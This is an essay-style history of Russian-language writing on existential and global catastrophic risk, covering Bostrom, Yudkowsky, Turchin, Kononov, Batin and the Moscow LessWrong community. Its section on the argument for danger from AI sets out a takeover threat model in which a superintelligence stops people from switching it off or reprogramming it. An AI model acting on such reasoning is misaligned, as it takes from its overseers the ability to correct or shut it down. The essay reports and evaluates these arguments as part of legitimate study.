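# Russian-language writing on global catastrophic risk and the Moscow rationalist community

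## Existential risk, Russian transhumanism and LessWrong: the starting point

From about 2007, a handful of Russian-speaking writers described, in Russian and later in English, how humanity might die out, including through dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), and what people could do to prevent it. The most prolific of them, Alexey Turchin, came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. From about 2011, a second group met in Moscow to discuss LessWrong, an English-language website about better reasoning and the risks of AI, and from 2015 its members ran a club called Kocherga. The two groups overlapped and drew on the same English texts, but they started from different worries. Most Russian transhumanists saw death from ageing as the great evil, while for LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, it was AI built without enough care.

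### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its name and its usual definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the term for a risk whose bad outcome would either destroy all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local (affecting a country or people) or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover, and terminal if the harm kills or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Among personal harms, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local ones, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can live through it.

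Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk and covers any risk of serious harm on a world scale, including harm that humanity would survive. Examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom calls both horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on such risks, defines existential risk more loosely than Bostrom does. Its definition, quoted in *Timeline of existential risk*, also covers a disaster that kills a large part of humanity and leaves the survivors unable to rebuild present standards of living.

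Bostrom's existential risks include outcomes other than extinction. He calls sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further, for instance because civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal and oil. A "shriek" is a technologically advanced future that realises only a small part of what was possible, such as one shaped by a single selfish ruler. A "whimper" is a slow and irreversible loss of whatever people now value. The idea of humanity ending itself is much older than these terms. In 1844 the Russian writer Prince Vladimir Odoevsky published a story in which an overcrowded and exhausted mankind follows a "Last Messiah" and blows up the planet.

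Bostrom ranks these disasters above the ones people recover from, first because of their scale. The world wars and the great epidemics were terrible for their victims, he writes, but they did not decide the long-term fate of the species. Extinction would kill everyone then alive and prevent every later generation from existing. People have learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and poisonous foods by trial and error, but after an existential disaster nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Protection against extinction is also a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Future generations, who have the most at stake, cannot contribute at all.

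Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no date, so the estimate is of little use as a forecast. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, since he held that even a 1 per cent chance would justify serious work. He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster. He meant it as a guide to priorities and accepted that other moral aims exist.

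The ranking depends on how much one cares about people who do not exist yet. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius interviewed Émile Torres, a critic who objects that the concept of existential risk made the lost future the worst part of extinction, whereas earlier writers thought first of the billions who would die. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+*, added that he seldom met this way of thinking among the transhumanists he dealt with between 2007 and 2010. A reader who rejects this view can still think extinction the worst of disasters, though by a much smaller margin.

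### The argument for danger from AI

In the argument about AI, "intelligence" has a narrow sense, the power to reach goals in many different situations. The argument doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or hating anyone. People dominate other animals through planning, tools and cooperation, and hardly at all through strength. On this view, a system far better at planning than people are could therefore get its way against them. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people in practically every kind of thinking. When Bostrom describes a superintelligence destroying humanity, he explicitly assumes that its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so.

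Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues cite I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to explain how superhuman AI might arise. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer. Each improved version would be better at finding the next improvement, and the machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". Bostrom describes the same loop for a human mind copied into a computer, and notes that if it happened suddenly, one mind could become superhuman while everyone else's intelligence stayed about the same.

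In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated how fast things could go by imagining a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one. It would do some 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He guessed that a week might also be enough for it to get from solving protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, to building its own molecular machinery. He said that he had made up the scenario and that, with so much time to think, he might find a better route.

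The third step is that anyone who writes down a goal for a machine will leave out much that seems too obvious to mention, and a machine that pursues the goal as written has no reason to respect what is missing. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. The programmers' mistake was to make solving the problem the machine's highest goal, when people wanted the solution only as a means to something else.

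Programmers repair faults in ordinary programs, but they may not be able to do this with a superintelligence. If people switch off or reprogram a machine, it will not reach its present goal, so a good plan for almost any goal includes stopping them. A system weaker than its makers might try this and fail, but a much stronger one would succeed, so its makers would have only one attempt at getting its goals right. This applies Bostrom's point about trial and error to a single technology.

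Any of these steps can fail on its own. If self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, or takes decades, people will have many chances to find faults in systems they can still switch off. If builders find a better way of giving a machine goals than spelling them out, the mathematical example loses much of its force. In the 2000s nobody could test any of this, because no system came close to the ones in the argument. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the "bangs" roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway and it could help with the other risks.

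To address the problem, Yudkowsky proposed working on the machine's goals before building it. He called the result "Friendly AI", which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets out the design at length, and Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's work for a fuller treatment of faulty goals. "AI alignment" is the later and now more common name for the general problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend.

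### LessWrong and its offshoots

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's difficulty in explaining all this. According to LessWrong's own history, he had run a mailing list for transhumanists since about 2001 and found many of its members unable to reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. He decided to teach the reasoning first, hoping this would produce AI safety researchers. From November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis of LessWrong, where anyone could contribute. His essays on reasoning, the Sequences, are the site's founding texts. Many readers found the site through his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), fan fiction whose hero applies scientific method to magic. The site was busiest between 2011 and 2013, when it drew over 15,000 page views a day.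 Many leading members then left for their own blogs or for work elsewhere, and the site was quiet until after 2016.

The people around LessWrong call themselves the rationalist community. Some of them moved from essays to practice through the Center for Applied Rationality, which developed techniques for better thinking and taught them, mostly in person. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with given time and money, grew up alongside the community and shared many of its members. Russian readers built their own version of the community. *Lesswrong In Russian*, by Deku-shrub and Matyukhin, records a separate Russian-language site and a couple of regular meetup groups.

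### The Russian Transhumanist Movement

Russian transhumanism, unlike its American counterpart, had a forerunner in Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian. In the second half of the nineteenth century he taught that humanity's "common cause" was to defeat death and bring back everyone who had ever lived. His followers still meet in Moscow. The Russian Transhumanist Movement, which dates from 2003, was secular but also centred on immortality. Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a Social Movement"), report that it began its public work with a website named Bessmertie.ru, after the Russian word for immortality. Most of its members are therefore immortalists, transhumanists whose first aim is to end death from ageing. Polyakova (2015), in *Социальные практики российского трансгуманизма* ("Social Practices of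 Russian Transhumanism"), a hostile account, writes that the Movement led the Russian scene until 2011 and gave priority to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Valerija Pride, a physicist by training, founded the cryonics company KrioRus with two partners in 2006 (the date given in The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*), and in 2008 she froze her own mother. Another co-founder, Danila Medvedev, sat on the Movement's coordination council.

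The mission statement that Cheremnykh and Gubanov quote does warn that uncontrolled "supertechnologies" could destroy humanity if people stay passive, though the passage names no particular technology. In daily life, other things came first. Kuchinov's *Anya Bernstein* is an interview with the Harvard anthropologist, who did a year and a half of fieldwork among Russian transhumanists. They told her that without work on life extension everyone would certainly be dead within a hundred years, so they would avoid dying first and think about the future afterwards. She also noticed that they took it for granted that there would always be electricity and someone to top up the liquid nitrogen, which is close to the opposite of worrying about global catastrophe. Bernstein first visited KrioRus in 2013, so her evidence bears on the 2000s only indirectly, but it fits what the Movement's members had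 built by then. It seems that only a few of them were concerned about AI.

Turchin was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and joined the transhumanists in 2007. The Lifeboat Foundation is an American group concerned with threats to human survival. Its *Advisory Board* page credits him with all the Russian translations on the foundation's site, which include Bostrom's 2002 paper and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.

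Bostrom's paper considers the possibility that a good future must include as many as possible of the people alive today. If so, a long delay, such as eighty years, would itself be an existential disaster, even if everything went smoothly in the end, because nearly all of them would have died before that future arrived. A note, which Turchin translated into Russian in *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания*, puts the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. Bostrom declined to say whether a good future must meet this condition, a question that mattered a good deal to immortalists who also wanted to avoid a catastrophe with AI.

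### People, books and places to come

- 2007 to 2011: Alexey Turchin writes the first Russian surveys of human extinction, among them *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.
- 2010: Turchin starts work at Science for Life Extension, a Moscow foundation under the businessman Mikhail Batin.
- 2011: LessWrong readers begin to meet in Moscow. In the same year the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov launches Russia 2045, a separate movement that hopes to move human minds into artificial bodies.
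- 2012: *Futurology*, by Batin and Turchin, sets immortality and global catastrophe side by side.
- 2015: Kocherga opens in Moscow as an anticafe, a café that charges for time spent and gives drinks, snacks and games free. Vyacheslav Matyukhin is one of its founders.
- 2015 to 2020: Turchin publishes his "roadmaps", one-page charts of risks and remedies, and moves into English-language journals.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

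## The first Russian surveys of human extinction, 2007 to 2011

Turchin came to the subject partly as a translator. By the end of 2008 he had also written two books, one of them published only online. The Perm philosopher Vnutskikh (2017), in *Global Catastrophic Risks in the Light of Unified Objectively Determined Universal Process Concept*, introduces him as the Russian Transhumanist Movement's expert on global catastrophes and a well-known promoter of the subject in Russia. Other Russians also wrote about extinction in those years. Alexander Kononov, a security engineer at the Russian Academy of Sciences, developed a theory of how civilisation could become indestructible. He cited neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and reached a quite different view of what people should do.

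### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in Russian

Besides Bostrom's *Existential Risks* and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, the Lifeboat Foundation lists two more translations by Turchin. One is Bostrom's primer on the Doomsday argument, an attempt to estimate humanity's future from the number of people born so far. The other is Yudkowsky's second chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on the mental errors that distort people's judgment of such dangers. The translations have no firm dates. Yudkowsky released the AI chapter as a free draft with a 2007 copyright, and Oxford University Press published the volume in 2008. Turchin probably worked from the drafts. If so, Russians could read the chapters at about the same time as everyone else.

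In a note in Turchin's Russian text, Bostrom remarks that a million dollars would noticeably increase the amount of research on existential risk but would make almost no difference if spent on world peace. His remark suggests that the field was so small that any newcomer, even a single translator, could make a difference.

The AI chapter argued against a plan that might appeal to transhumanists who fear AI, which is to make humans much cleverer first and then deal with the machines. Yudkowsky considered the extreme version, in which engineers scan a brain neuron by neuron and gradually upgrade the copy. The computer running the copy would need more computing power than the brain itself, because it would have to simulate the messy biology. To upgrade the copy without driving it mad, the engineers would also have to understand in detail how a brain produces intelligence. With that much computing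 power and knowledge, they could already have built an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft. He allowed that some easier and safer method of enhancement might exist, and said that he might change jobs if it did.

Yudkowsky also sorted the ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. One well-funded group can carry out a local strategy, while a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. Stopping a dangerous technology altogether usually takes unanimity, which he thought impossible to get. If the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement settles the outcome for everyone, a careful majority of builders gives no protection against one careless builder, but a single group that makes a Friendly AI first is enough. Yudkowsky thought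 such sharp jumps were the most likely course, though he had no precise calculation to support this. His plan therefore relied on a few specialists and gave the general public little to do. Turchin next wrote for the public.

### Two books and their dates

In *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World"), Turchin (2008) described twenty-six ways the world could end. Evropa published the book as a 320-page paperback. A catalogue at Moscow State University lists it under history, sociology, politics and ethnography.

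The other book was *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, subtitled "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century". The text went online in 2008, and a printed edition followed in 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, lists the book as Turchin (2008) and Bostrom's preface to it, *Parenthetical word*, as Bostrom (2008). A fuller entry for the preface, which the institute posted in December 2015, describes the work as an "online book". The printed Russian edition, which Vnutskikh cites, was published in Moscow by URSS and LKI and has 431 pages.

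The book was the second volume of Dialogues about the Future, a series edited by I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd. "Prajd" is another transliteration of "Pride", so the second editor was almost certainly Valerija Pride of KrioRus. With its preface from Oxford and its place in a series, the book was aimed at more scholarly readers than the paperback.

There is also an English edition, but it had little success. The institute lists it as published in 2008 by Lulu.com, a self-publishing service, though it may have carried that date over from the Russian text. Turchin later said that his attempts to translate the book hadn't worked well and that he was slowly turning its content into articles. The English title of Bostrom's preface suggests problems with the translation. *Vvodnoye slovo* ordinarily means a few words of introduction, but in grammar it means a parenthetical word, and the translator,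 human or machine, seems to have picked the wrong sense. Turchin's English articles, such as *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), reached readers the book had not.

### From single dangers to chains of events

Turchin has said that he likes to make complete lists. A list of dangers is a natural start for a survey of extinction, and Bostrom's paper is largely a list too. But a list presents each danger separately. Turchin thought it crucial to examine how one disaster leads to another, and he tried to work this out in *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.

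Suppose two disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given century, and humanity could survive either one but not both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If the first instead causes the second half the time, the chance of both rises to 5 per cent. Each disaster is still as likely as before, so someone who only adds up the entries on the list would miss the increase.

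Vnutskikh cites two examples of the same thing from the English-language volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its editors, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, observe that a nuclear war would do much of its damage through the climate. The economist Robin Hanson adds that modern societies are so complex and specialised that a fairly small shock could bring down far more than it hits directly. If these effects combined, a war that killed only part of humanity would also change the climate and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in it. Those countries couldn't import food or spare parts, because the trade that supplied them would have collapsed. People who could have survived any one of these problems would face all of them at once.

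In an article for the Lifeboat Foundation, Turchin described a stranger chain of events, involving a hostile message from space. Radio astronomers pick up a signal that begins with video. They recognise it easily because regular markers separate the lines and pictures, as in old television broadcasts. In the video, extraterrestrials teach their language and promise great benefits to anyone who runs the computer code that follows. If the code is a hostile AI, its senders have reached Earth without a spaceship, because people here do the building for them. Each step looks reasonable to the people taking it. A warning wouldn't be enough. Any country with a big enough radio telescope could receive the code and only one has to run it, so safety would need what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy.

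There is good reason to distrust scenarios of this kind, because each added step makes a story more vivid but less likely. If four steps each have an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening is about 6 per cent. The defence is that many different chains of events can lead to the same outcome, so the total danger may be considerable even when each chain is improbable. This is reasonable, but nobody can count the chains, so it doesn't show whether the total danger is large or small.

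Turchin once drew a causal map of all global risks, from the beginning of evolution and the accumulation of human biases to the end. It had so many tangled elements that it was hard to read, and he concluded that people understand such maps better when they have fewer than ten elements.

### Putting a number on extinction

Insurers work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. The chance of extinction can't be worked out this way, because extinction would happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. Turchin concluded that probability has a different meaning here and can only show how much one would stake on one scenario against another. He said the numbers on one of his later charts were "more or less arbitrary", chosen to show that the risks were high and growing and that they came to about 50 per cent in total. For that total he relied on other writers, such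 as the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 per cent over the coming centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put it at 50 per cent over one century. Those figures were also personal judgments, and adopting them did not make them more reliable.

Bostrom had defended the use of personal judgments with the example of the first atomic bomb. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but the people who had to decide didn't know that. In the passage that Vnutskikh quotes, Bostrom argues that a risk is real for the purpose of a decision whenever the best available knowledge doesn't rule it out. This shows why somebody has to make an estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

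Turchin discussed another reason the past is a poor guide in two essays, *Observer Fate* and *Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle*. People can only look back on a history that they survived. Imagine a thousand planets with life, each with an even chance of losing all of it in any period of 100 million years. After 400 million years, about sixty still have life. Any thinking beings there would look back on 400 million years without such a disaster, and they may well decide that their planet is safe. Ćirković, Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg later called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow". It applies only to disasters big enough to remove the observers, and there are ways around it. Craters on the Moon, for instance, show how often large rocks pass through this part of space, whether or not anyone on Earth survived the impacts here.

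The Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter thought of and Leslie developed, is a more ambitious attempt to forecast humanity's future from very little information. It starts from a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all humans ever born, which is very roughly 100 billion for people alive today. The premise is that people should think of themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion people in all, the chance of drawing any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion. If it spreads and lasts, and the total reaches 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion. The rank that people actually have is therefore a thousand times likelier if humanity ends soon.

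Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, turns this into a forecast. Someone who initially gives early extinction a 1 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by a thousand gives 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91 per cent, without using any facts about asteroids, bombs or AI.

Most people who meet the Doomsday Argument feel that it is wrong, but they disagree about why. One objection is that the argument treats each person as a random draw from a pool, and it is unclear who belongs in that pool. It might include early hominids, or the altered descendants that transhumanists hope for, and the answer changes with the choice. Another objection is that a future with a thousand times as many people also has a thousand times as many chances for any given person to exist. Anyone who counts their own existence as evidence for a large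 population must therefore shift the odds a thousandfold back towards the larger future, which returns them to 1 to 99 and cancels the argument exactly. But the same reasoning would favour any theory with more people in it, however odd. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, a 1999 paper by Bostrom, defends the argument against several objections. The argument is more useful for testing ideas about probability than for predicting when humanity will end.

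Yudkowsky's second chapter is about the people who make the estimates. According to the summary that Vnutskikh quotes, people are overconfident and fix on one picture of the future. They can't remember any case of total extermination, and they treat good news about a technology's benefits as evidence that it is safe. Films in which the world is always saved have distorted their judgment. Because extinction is so unpleasant to think about, they look harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it might.

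Bostrom was more careful about research on bias than many who later relied on it. In the notes to the Russian version of his paper, he discusses the finding that most drivers think themselves better than average. He points out that 75 per cent of drivers may really be better than the average driver, if a few terrible ones pull the average down. He also wonders whether early studies of bias taught the public to judge risks better, so that later researchers were measuring something that had already changed. Bias can lead people to overestimate risks as well as underestimate them, since someone who has written a book about the end of the world, for example, has reasons to find it likely.

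### The probe to the Earth's core

While working on *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* in 2008, Turchin asked a geologist named Aranovich, an old friend of his late mother's husband, for his opinion of it. They discussed Stevenson's probe, a proposal to send instruments to the Earth's core inside a huge drop of molten iron that would melt its way down through the mantle. Turchin estimated that it would need at least 60,000 tons of iron, and thought the plan possible in theory but hopeless in practice. Ćirković had argued against trying it. The probe would leave a channel of molten debris, and pressure from below might force material up the channel. The gas released could act like a gigantic volcanic eruption, change the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth.

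Aranovich replied that his institute had designed a better probe, a nuclear reactor that would melt the rock with its own heat. It would be simpler and cheaper than the iron and travel 1,000 kilometres a month, reaching the core, which begins about 2,900 kilometres down, in roughly three months. The details were secret, and there was no money to build it. Turchin suggested never building it, because it could become the cheapest and most effective doomsday weapon and could be used to blackmail the whole world in the manner of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

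The story relies on Turchin's memory of one conversation, and the physics is doubtful. The catastrophe requires a channel that stays open for hundreds or thousands of kilometres, but the weight of the surrounding rock would tend to squeeze it shut. Turchin was most surprised that he had come across the design by accident, through a family friend who had no connection to extinction research and hadn't fully seen what it might be used for. Having learned of this one so easily, he wondered how many other ways of destroying humanity specialists in other fields know about.

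Listing dangers helps people guard against them but also shows malicious readers where to look. Turchin thought he could tell the story of the reactor because the film *The China Syndrome* had already made something like it familiar and the technical details were secret. When he later asked readers to point out risks missing from a chart, he told them to send dangerous ideas privately, and to say only that an idea existed if even mentioning it might raise the chance of extinction. He had offered prizes for ideas about preventing catastrophe, but he offered none for new risks because he didn't want to encourage people to be too creative. These rules are sensible, but they depend on each contributor recognizing which ideas are dangerous, and Aranovich, a professional, had not seen the danger in his own institute's design.

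### Kononov's indestructible civilisation

Kononov was a senior researcher at the Academy's Institute of Systems Analysis, with more than a hundred publications on cyber security and risk management. He set out his theory in *The problem of mankind indestructibility in disastrously unpredictable environment*. There he refers to a speech that Kazakhstan's president gave in October 2006 as a speech of "last year", so he was writing in 2007.

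Kononov begins by arguing that civilisation's surroundings could destroy it at any time, and that it has survived so far through luck that is unlikely to last. His list of threats starts with supervolcanoes, solar flares, asteroids and perhaps malicious aliens. It goes on to weapons of mass destruction, environmental ruin and the unforeseen effects of new technology, and ends with dangers to the whole galaxy or universe. The list doesn't include AI, but it does include slow progress, which he calls "self-extermination" because a civilisation that holds back its technology may have no time to prepare for the next natural disaster. Yudkowsky feared that technology would come too soon, but Kononov was at least as afraid that it would come too late.

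He calls indestructibility the "supertask" of civilisation. He says that if people neglect it, other great aims lose most of their meaning, and the first he names is longer life. Most Russian transhumanists ranked longer life above indestructibility.

Kononov thinks humanity faces too many threats to guard against each one, so it must spread through space and stop depending on any single place. The first stage is to set up colonies throughout the solar system that could manage without the Earth, which he expects to take about a thousand years. Dangerous industry would move off the planet, and the Earth would become a place for holidays and retirement. Independence from the Sun and its planets would take tens of thousands of years more. After that he looks forward to independence from the galaxy and eventually from the universe, perhaps by moving to other universes or making new ones.

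Kononov also proposes what he calls the Ethical Filter Law. It holds that any civilisation powerful enough to spread between the stars is also powerful enough to destroy itself, so only those with high ethical standards will get that far. Others perish in their own wars, or waste so much effort on them that a natural disaster catches them unprepared. The psychologist Akop Nazaretyan, whom Kononov credits, had already proposed a milder version, in which more powerful technology requires a culture better able to restrain it. Nazaretyan's monograph on violence and self-organisation reached its second edition in 2008, and Korotayev (2008) discussed the monograph for English readers in *Book review*.

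The law is hard to accept as it stands. A civilisation might survive by luck, or because one power had conquered all the others. Kononov dismisses the second possibility because he thinks totalitarian societies ruin their own people's abilities and can't keep up technical progress, but he is generalising from a few human regimes to the whole cosmos. The programme in space also has a weakness. Distance protects against a volcano or an asteroid, but not against the weapons and quarrels people would take with them, or against a superintelligence that could build spaceships. A thousand years is also a long time to wait, given that the subtitle of Turchin's book refers to the twenty-first century.

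Kononov deals better with a danger in his own idea, which is that rulers could use the survival of civilisation as an excuse for exploiting the people alive now. Part of his answer is his definition of "competitiveness". He means the ability to withstand disasters, and he doesn't want nations to compete with each other. He thinks every death weakens civilisation, since the person who died might have saved somebody or invented something, and he mentions the million or so people who kill themselves each year. The other part is a "culture of memory", in which families keep digital records of every person and hand them down so that nobody is forgotten. He hoped this would make leaders more careful about demanding sacrifices for the sake of the future. It seems a weak defence against a government ready to demand them, but few writers on extinction at the time raised the problem.

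When Kononov posted an English version on LessWrong, a moderator took it down, calling it insane and objecting to an advertising script on the page. Another participant didn't find it "outstandingly insane" and thought low ratings from readers would deal with it, though the advertisement did justify a temporary ban. The moderator then admitted he might have overreacted. Kononov asked what was insane, since his ideas were popular in some scientific circles in Russia. He was advised to post one idea at a time, in a single paragraph, and to stop translating from "pseudosciencey Russian", a style the Russians on the site knew well and hated. He removed the advertisement and the moderators restored the post. The argument was about style, and nobody discussed whether humanity should spread into space or whether the ethical filter exists. The exchange shows how far apart Russian academic philosophy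 and LessWrong were, even for people who shared a language and a subject.

### How Russian philosophers answered

Kononov's faith in space had a long history. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1911 that there was no end to life or to the progress of humanity. In *Будущее человечества* ("The Future of Humanity"), the philosophers A. D. Ursul and T. A. Ursul (2012) set this view against the new writing on extinction. They wrote just after 21 December 2012, the supposed Maya date for the end of the world. They recognise the study of catastrophes that could kill everyone as a field of research, name Bostrom, Turchin and Yudkowsky as its representatives, and cite *Futurology. XXI Century*, Turchin's later book with Batin. They accept that humanity could destroy itself, and say that getting rid of nuclear weapons wouldn't remove the danger, because an economy that ruins its environment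 could do it too. But they think a species that settles space might go on indefinitely, which they call "social immortality".

They argue cautiously that natural science alone can't show that humanity must end or that it will last, because the answer depends partly on what people do, and no one could have predicted spaceflight from the laws of nature. They contrast this with the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov's vision of thinking beings in the far future who deliberately destroy themselves to set a dying universe alight again. Their survey of dangers is less careful. They date the eruptions of the Yellowstone supervolcano to about 2.1 million, 1.2 million and 640,000 years ago, infer that it erupts about every 600,000 years, and conclude that the next eruption is approaching. But the gaps between those dates are 900,000 and 560,000 years, which are too different to establish a regular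 cycle, and their average would put the next eruption some 90,000 years away.

Vnutskikh objects to the concept of global catastrophic risk itself. He writes as a dialectical materialist, opens with a quotation from Lenin, and believes that the world as a whole develops in a lawful, progressive way, even through sudden breaks. He argues that Bostrom and his colleagues disconnect the future from the past and treat all possibilities as equal. The second charge is unfair. He bases it on Bostrom's remark that a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could destroy humanity at any moment. That remark does not imply that all possibilities are equally likely, and Bostrom ranked disasters by probability in the same paper. Vnutskikh also cites quantum entanglement as evidence that the world is connected, but entanglement links the results of measurements on particles and has no bearing on whether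 civilisations survive.

His point about method is better. He argues that nobody can use known laws to predict a catastrophe unlike any before it, and asks whether studying such events still counts as science. Asteroid research clearly does, since astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. The question was much harder to answer for AI when Turchin wrote his first books, because the case for AI risk still rested entirely on argument.

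## Immortality or catastrophe: the Futurology book of 2012

In 2010 Turchin began working for a Moscow foundation that aimed to end ageing. Two years later he and its head, Mikhail Batin, published *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe*, a 263-page hardback from BINOM, a publisher of textbooks and popular science. The book discussed how humanity might end, as Turchin's 2008 books had, but also held out the hope that its readers might never die of old age.

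### Mikhail Batin and Science for Life Extension

Batin, born in 1972, made his career in Kostroma, a regional capital north-east of Moscow. He trained as a social worker, started a consulting firm in 1995 and won a seat in the regional parliament in 2004, where he chaired the committee on social policy. He also led the region's trade union federation for three years. In an interview, *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, he says his interest in ageing began in 1999, when he was working with gifted children and on other social projects. He realised that however well he did his job, everyone he helped would become frail and die. At about the same time he began to hear of research suggesting that science might one day solve ageing.

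Batin's first book on the subject, *Лекарства от старости* ("Cures for Old Age"), came out in 2007 and argued for "scientific immortalism". It appealed to national as well as personal worries. Russian men were living to 58 on average and women to 72, some fifteen years less than other Europeans, and Batin cited a United Nations forecast that Russia could lose a fifth of its population by 2020. In fact, the population was slightly larger in 2020 than in 2007, even without Crimea. Russians' short lives were also a weak argument for research on ageing, because heart disease, alcohol and accidents explained much of the gap, and other countries had reduced all three without slowing ageing.

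Also in 2007, Batin founded a life extension society that held rallies and organised petitions, and he eventually won the regional government's support. A short profile, *Mikhail Batin*, dates the Science for Life Extension Foundation to 2008. The foundation supported laboratory research and helped organise scientific conferences on the genetics of ageing. In July 2012, the same year as the book, Batin's circle helped launch in Moscow a political party devoted to longevity, which its supporters called the first in the world.

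Batin believes politics has to come before science, because biologists can't get the money they need until the public demands it. One of his models is Mary Lasker, who campaigned for American cancer research funding before there were results to justify it. He also describes a Soviet life-extension programme, planned for a hundred institutes, that never started, partly because officials in Kyiv and Moscow quarrelled over it. His own method depended on rallying voters, which he says became virtually impossible as the Russian authorities grew more repressive. He helped found a new organisation, Open Longevity, in 2020 and moved to Los Angeles after the war in Ukraine began.

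He calls himself "anti-death" and counts work against malaria, hunger and road accidents as part of the same struggle. He concentrates on ageing because it kills the most people. By that reasoning he should also care about extinction, which would kill everyone. Yet in the interview, about ten years after the book, he mentions neither extinction nor dangerous AI, though he says he dreams of a social network that would teach itself to get better at changing people's minds about death. Most of the material on catastrophe therefore probably came from Turchin, who had been collecting it since 2007.

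### Two futures for one century

Batin and Turchin argue that this century will bring either physical immortality or everyone's death, and that the outcome will depend largely on whether anyone builds a self-improving AI. Physical immortality here means a body that doesn't wear out, though people could still die in accidents or wars. The publisher is more cautious, writing in its summary only that the choice "might happen in this century". The publisher adds that each person shares responsibility for which future happens, and that Batin and Turchin want readers to take practical steps towards longer life and against catastrophe.

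AI matters to both halves of the thesis. Ageing involves many processes that affect one another, and biologists have made slow progress in separating them. A superintelligence that could do centuries of biological research in a few years might benefit people alive now, but it could also kill them if its makers gave it the wrong goal.

The subtitle leaves out several possible outcomes. A hundred years of research on ageing could pass without a cure or a catastrophe. Or doctors could cure ageing in 2060 and a war could kill everyone in 2080. Another possibility is one of Bostrom's "shrieks", such as a world in which one selfish ruler controls the technology and never dies. Batin wanted to recruit people, and two outcomes make a better slogan than four or five. But readers who accept the slogan may conclude that any progress against ageing is also progress against extinction, which doesn't follow.

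### Asimov's laws and the number pi

Most readers would already have known the three laws for making robots safe that Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 science fiction story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless this breaks the first law, and protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Batin and Turchin reject the scheme because "harm" has no definition. Since the second and third laws are both subject to the first, a machine that misunderstands harm will misapply all three.

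Harm is hard to define. Surgeons cut people open to help them. Smoking harms smokers, but locking up their cigarettes arguably harms them in another way. The first law also forbids failing to prevent harm, so a robot that took it literally would have to interfere with anyone who smoked, drove or climbed mountains, and could protect them best by keeping them indoors. Asimov built many of his plots on this problem. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear, and they suffer much more when they learn the truth.

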